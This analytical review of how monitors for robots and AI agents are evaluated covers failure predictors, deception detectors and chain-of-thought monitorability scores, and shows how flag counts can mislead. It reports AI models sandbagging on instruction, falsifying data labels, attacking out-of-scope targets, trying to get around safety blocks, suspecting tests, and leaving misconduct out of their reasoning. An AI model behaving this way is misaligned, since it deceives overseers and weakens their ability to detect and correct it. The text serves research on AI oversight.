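Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used replay to test monitors for simulated robot arms. They saved the robot's state every few steps and ran 128,340 continuations from the saved states, with and without a scripted recovery movement. They also calculated whether it pays to stop and restart the task after an alarm. Restarting is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate on successful runs stays below

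f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × (time saved per detected failure) / (net cost of a false alarm),

where p is the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures the monitor detects.

One monitor raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress. In the main test, p was 13.7% and d was 88%. The researchers assumed that a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs, so stopping a failure early saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm cost about 1.24. This gives

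f* = 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%.

The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worse than never intervening if its rate were above about 3%.

These limits are strict partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, which wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the limit would rise to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth using. The finding that monitors lose more than they save may therefore not apply to machines that can hurt someone.

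The researchers applied five conventional measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of real monitor and test set. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 resulting checks, but none of the 15 combinations showed a clear saving over never intervening. This mismatch arose partly because failed runs always lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

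A clock that stopped every run at step 168 led to 0.004 resets per completed task, against 0.084 for the progress monitor, but it did not improve on never intervening. Five of the 15 combinations beat random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did a deliberately inverted version of the progress monitor, on all four of its test sets. Testers should therefore compare a monitor with doing nothing as well as with chance.

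Interventions can also harm language-model agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. It ranked a failure above a success 94% of the time. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

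If the agent fails on a share p of tasks, and intervening rescues a share r of the failures and disrupts a share d of the successes, the change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these rates by running 50 tasks with and without the monitor. In a household simulation, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail on more than 82% of tasks for intervention to help. It failed on 89%, and the full test showed a gain of up to 2.8 percentage points.

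With a success rate of 11%, the pilot's 50 tasks include only five or six successes from which to estimate d. Chance also inflates both r and d. If an agent succeeds on any task with probability one half, running it twice without a monitor would appear to rescue 50% of its failures and disrupt 50% of its successes. The net change is still right on average, but running the unmonitored agent twice would show how much of r and d comes from chance.

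Better failure prediction wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because some failing runs can't be rescued. Among cases where a predictor put the risk of failure at 70% or more, Zhang and colleagues found that the best action was to call in an expert in 46% and to give up in 48%. They therefore trained a monitor on the outcomes of interventions instead of on failures. In a live test on 300 tasks, this monitor handed over to a stronger model on 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for a monitor that predicted failure, yet more tasks succeeded (45% compared with 37%).

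If a monitor makes an agent start again, the evaluation needs a further control, because some retries would succeed wherever the alarms fell. The unmonitored agent should get the same number of retries, assigned at random. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

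## Judging monitors of language models when intent cannot be observed

When a simulated robot arm fails, the tester can see the failure and check whether the monitor's alarm was right. Many monitors for language models are meant to detect something harder to see, such as whether a model is trying to deceive its users. Two models can write the same false sentence, one by mistake and one to mislead, and a tester who reads only the sentence can't tell which model meant to mislead.

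Some of these monitors read only a model's answers and actions, such as the commands an agent runs. Others read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Both kinds are usually a second language model with instructions on what to look for. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Researchers train a probe on examples labelled honest or deceptive, and need more labelled examples to test it.

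### Errors, role-play and lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a tester has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

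A deceptive act can be a habit instead of a plan. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Testers can investigate whether an act is planned by changing what the audience seems to know. For example, if a dog whines to go out and keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Testers can run similar experiments on models, but each behaviour needs its own experiment.

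The model may also be role-playing. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret-service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but added descriptions of its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as in a short story. MASK would label this dishonest, although an author doesn't deceive anyone by writing a character who lies. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use. All but one rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the doubt.

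A prompt may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. After a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it change its answer. The researchers think the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

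Mixing scripted falsehoods and strategic lies in one test set can give a misleading score, because a detector may respond to one kind and not the other. If a test set has 90 scripted falsehoods and 10 strategic lies, a detector that catches all the scripted falsehoods and none of the strategic lies has a recall of 90%.

### Replacing intent with something easier to label

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all useful but none sufficient. A tester can look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. This makes examples easier to collect, but the tester still has to find out what the model believes. Developers can try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents that treat the belief as true. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible beliefs, so they still have to check the result.

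Researchers can also study apparent deception in realistic use, where the model's behavior often has more possible explanations. Or they can train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic ones, but they can't test whether it does without strategic examples.

The remaining workaround takes the labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is seldom in doubt, but this method misses deception that the model doesn't write about. Suppose 100 transcripts are deceptive and the model writes out its intent in 80 of them. This method labels the other 20 as honest. A monitor that only searches for written intent then appears to have a recall of 100%, while a perfect detector appears to raise 20 false alarms.

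The argument is strongest for conversations and weaker for agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. If an agent reports that all tests passed when its log shows that they failed, a tester can label the report false without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that detecting such specified conduct is useful and may be much more tractable. It may also be enough for many operators, who would want to know about the false report whatever caused it. But detecting such conduct doesn't establish whether the same monitor would recognise a model that was deliberately hiding something.

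### Misconduct on instruction

Evaluators can get labelled examples of misconduct by telling a model to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, describes an experiment in which OpenAI told models to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counted a question as sandbagged, or deliberately failed, if the model answered it correctly without the instruction and incorrectly with it. It then measured how many of these questions a monitor flagged.

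The labels for individual questions are still uncertain, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model always knows 70% of the answers and gets the rest right half the time, for an accuracy of 85%. If it takes the test twice with no instruction, 7.5% of the questions go from right to wrong by chance. Now suppose the instruction makes it deliberately fail a random 19% of questions, which lowers its accuracy to 69%. About 22% of questions then go from right to wrong, and more than a quarter of those are ordinary mistakes. A perfect monitor would therefore flag only 73% of the questions labeled as sandbagged. If the tester counted only questions that the model had answered correctly three times without the instruction, ordinary mistakes would make up about 10% of those labeled as sandbagged.

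A more basic limitation is that the model underperforms in the test because the tester told it to. A model that underperforms for its own reasons might leave different traces in its reasoning, and the test can't show whether a monitor would detect them.

Developers can instead train a model to misbehave without being instructed to. In one experiment, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Smith and colleagues question whether this behavior is strategic deception or a conditioned reflex.

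### Tasks whose outcome reveals the conduct

Other tests use tasks in which the result shows what the model did. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Random slips at the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases in those runs, so the falsification probably wasn't accidental, although the warning could also have made the model more careful.

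Apollo doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often wrote that it might be in a test. At one reasoning setting it did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The wording of a task can also change the rate. In a simulated cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

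When misconduct is rare, there are few cases for testing a monitor. If a monitor flagged 15 of Apollo's 17 cases, its estimated sensitivity would be 88%, but the true figure could be from about 64% to 99%. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) had no cases in one category because the model never misbehaved on the only public test of that type.

Even outcome labels can be wrong. In one test, OpenAI checked whether agents got the user's consent before certain actions. Staff read the transcripts that the monitor had apparently misjudged and found that most of the misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for instance about which actions required consent.

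### The monitorability score

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI assembled a suite of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). As OpenAI describes it, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader provides the correct answer. The suite has three types of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
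- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something the grader can measure reliably, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

The score is sensitivity times specificity, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its specificity is 0, and one that flags nothing scores 0 because its sensitivity is 0. A monitor that flags a share q of transcripts at random scores q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. Random flagging therefore can't get the best score, as it could with point adjustment. However, a monitor that catches a quarter of the bad transcripts and never raises a false alarm also scores 0.25, the same as flagging half the transcripts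 at random, even though it is far more useful.

Some versions of the score leave out specificity. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which ran six of the evaluations on 12 models, reports only sensitivity for the process tests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes its intervention score, which has no term for false alarms, from another benchmark, MonitorBench. A monitor that always flagged would score 1 on both measures.

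### Measuring the influence of a hint

Intervention tests need a special measure of sensitivity, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint changed. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set out the calculation. If the model gives the hinted answer with probability p₁ when the hint is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least a share

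R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. If p₁ is 80% and p₀ is 40%, R is 0.5. A monitor that flags a share π of the hinted answers gets a sensitivity of π/R, with a maximum of 1. It can reach this maximum by flagging the wrong half of the answers, so the measure applies to a set of transcripts and not to any single one.

Dividing by R also makes it easier to score well by chance. The full intervention score in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) combines this sensitivity with the geometric mean of two specificities. Suppose the score is the sensitivity multiplied by that mean, and a monitor flags half of all responses at random. When R is 0.5, its sensitivity is 1 and both specificities are 0.5, so it scores 0.5, twice the maximum for random flagging without the division. When R is 0.2, randomly flagging 20% of responses scores 0.8. Testers should therefore report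 the chance level for the values of R in their test.

Bürger and colleagues report only sensitivity because they don't think intervention tests provide reliable negative cases. A hint may have influenced a response even if the final answer differs from the one the hint suggested. They acknowledge that a model could get perfect sensitivity by describing everything in the prompt as influential.

Estimating R from few responses creates another bias. Suppose a hint has no effect, the model gives the hinted answer half the time, and the tester samples 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. The difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. In nearly half of such problems, the hint will seem to raise the rate of the hinted answer, by about 10 points on average. If the tester selects those problems and scores a monitor on the same responses, a monitor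 that correctly flags nothing gets a sensitivity of 0.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the public version of the suite, selecting problems on one set of responses and scoring them on another. It also drops any problem where the second set shows no positive effect, which probably reintroduces some of the selection bias that using separate sets avoids.

Bürger and colleagues used their measure to test an earlier claim that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact at a time from a patient's record and compared large samples of answers with and without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note querying thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The model had less than a 1% chance of giving these answers without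 reasoning. Yet a language-model judge almost never found that the reasoning actively used either fact.

These facts were harmless, and the models tested had at most 31 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to misconduct by larger models. It does show that a model can need its written reasoning and still leave out something that affects the answer. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to be more reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for.

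### What the suite found

OpenAI reports that monitors usually do better when a model writes longer chains of thought, and that monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions. It credits one of these general patterns to Guan and colleagues' original study.

By this measure, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra at most reasoning lengths, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also scored lower on Astra, but those that saw only its actions scored higher.

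OpenAI attributes most of the chain-of-thought gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Comparing the models at equal reasoning lengths therefore understates the decline. With both models set to medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter and it scored lower on almost every test. This comparison is closer to what an operator who switches models would experience.

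Some of Astra's higher action-only scores have explanations other than greater openness. On one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well, so monitors caught Astra more often. On another, Sol scored lower because some of its legitimate work looked like cheating and caused false alarms. A change in g-mean² can come from the monitor or from the model's conduct or style, so testers need to read the transcripts before interpreting it.

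### One bad transcript in 10,000

A test suite contains many bad transcripts, but in ordinary use they may be very rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones. Among a million transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, about 0.9%, are correct.

The monitor's g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89. A monitor with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has the same g-mean², but its flags are even less reliable:

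| Share of transcripts that are bad | Correct flags: 90% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | Correct flags: 99% sensitivity, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The first monitor's operator would have to read about 112 flagged transcripts to find one bad one. That may be worthwhile if the bad transcripts involve sabotage, but not if they only involve overstated confidence. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, a tester would have to run the monitor on about 33,000 good transcripts without a false alarm.

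A second monitor could recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, 45% of the remaining flags would be correct and overall sensitivity would fall to 81%. Since language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Flags in ordinary use

Some evidence about monitors comes from the flags they raise in ordinary use. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports OpenAI's figures on a monitor for the company's internal coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of recorded runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. Moderate-severity false alarms therefore occurred in fewer than about one in 10,000 runs, so this monitor avoids the large number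 of false flags in the example. The count of alerts doesn't show how many cases the monitor missed.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. In the LessWrong thread *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one commenter objects to this comparison. Employees probably report mostly conspicuous conduct, which is also easy for a monitor to catch. If there were only ten reports and the monitor flagged them all, its sensitivity to such conduct could still be as low as 74%.

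The highest alert level is even harder to evaluate. According to OpenAI, it has only gone off by mistake or on artificial test cases, so its record in real use can't show how often it would catch the broader misaligned plans it is meant to detect.

### When the number of flags falls

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its monitorability has decreased. The decrease in monitorability makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret.

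To count flags, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point. Its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a reduction of 53%. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 69%. It also can't be due to a change in workload, because both models had the same tasks.

In general, flags can fall because the model behaves better, because the monitor has become weaker, or because the monitor can no longer see the conduct. The following made-up cases all fit OpenAI's counts if there are no false alarms:

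| | Serious cases | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 81 | 90% | 73 |
| New model behaves better | 38 | 90% | 34 |
| Same conduct, weaker monitor or less visible evidence | 81 | 42% | 34 |
| Worse conduct, much less visible evidence | 120 | 28% | 34 |

OpenAI used the same monitor for both models. But OpenAI says it identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this undermines some of the evidence for Astra's better alignment, though not the results based on its behaviour.

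Those behavioural results suggest that Astra's conduct improved. After a safety check blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. After other warnings or restrictions, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra. Flags for searching for credentials also became more common with Astra, so the monitor must still have been able to detect some kinds of misconduct.

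Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the largest improvements came on tests that resembled a known incident. It says Sol's rate of misconduct was only two to three times Astra's in realistic work settings. That matches OpenAI's figures when the models had the standard instructions on asking for confirmation (8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra). Without those instructions, Sol's rate was 18.8%, more than five times Astra's 3.4%.

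Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. It mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check also relies on the chain of thought, so it would miss any suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

To correct the flag counts, a tester needs the monitor's sensitivity for each model. If it were 90% for Sol and 60% for Astra, the 73 and 34 flags would represent about 81 and 57 serious cases, and the reduction would be 30% instead of 53%. Estimating these sensitivities requires cases of misconduct identified some other way, such as from the outcome of a task or from a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Reviewers who see only the chain of thought may miss the same cases as the monitor.

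Incident counts have the same problem, since they include only the incidents someone discovered. Monitorability tests don't fully resolve it, because they rely on the model behaving the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Transformer, an AI news site, highlights OpenAI's warning that a misaligned model could mislead its developers about how easy it is to monitor.
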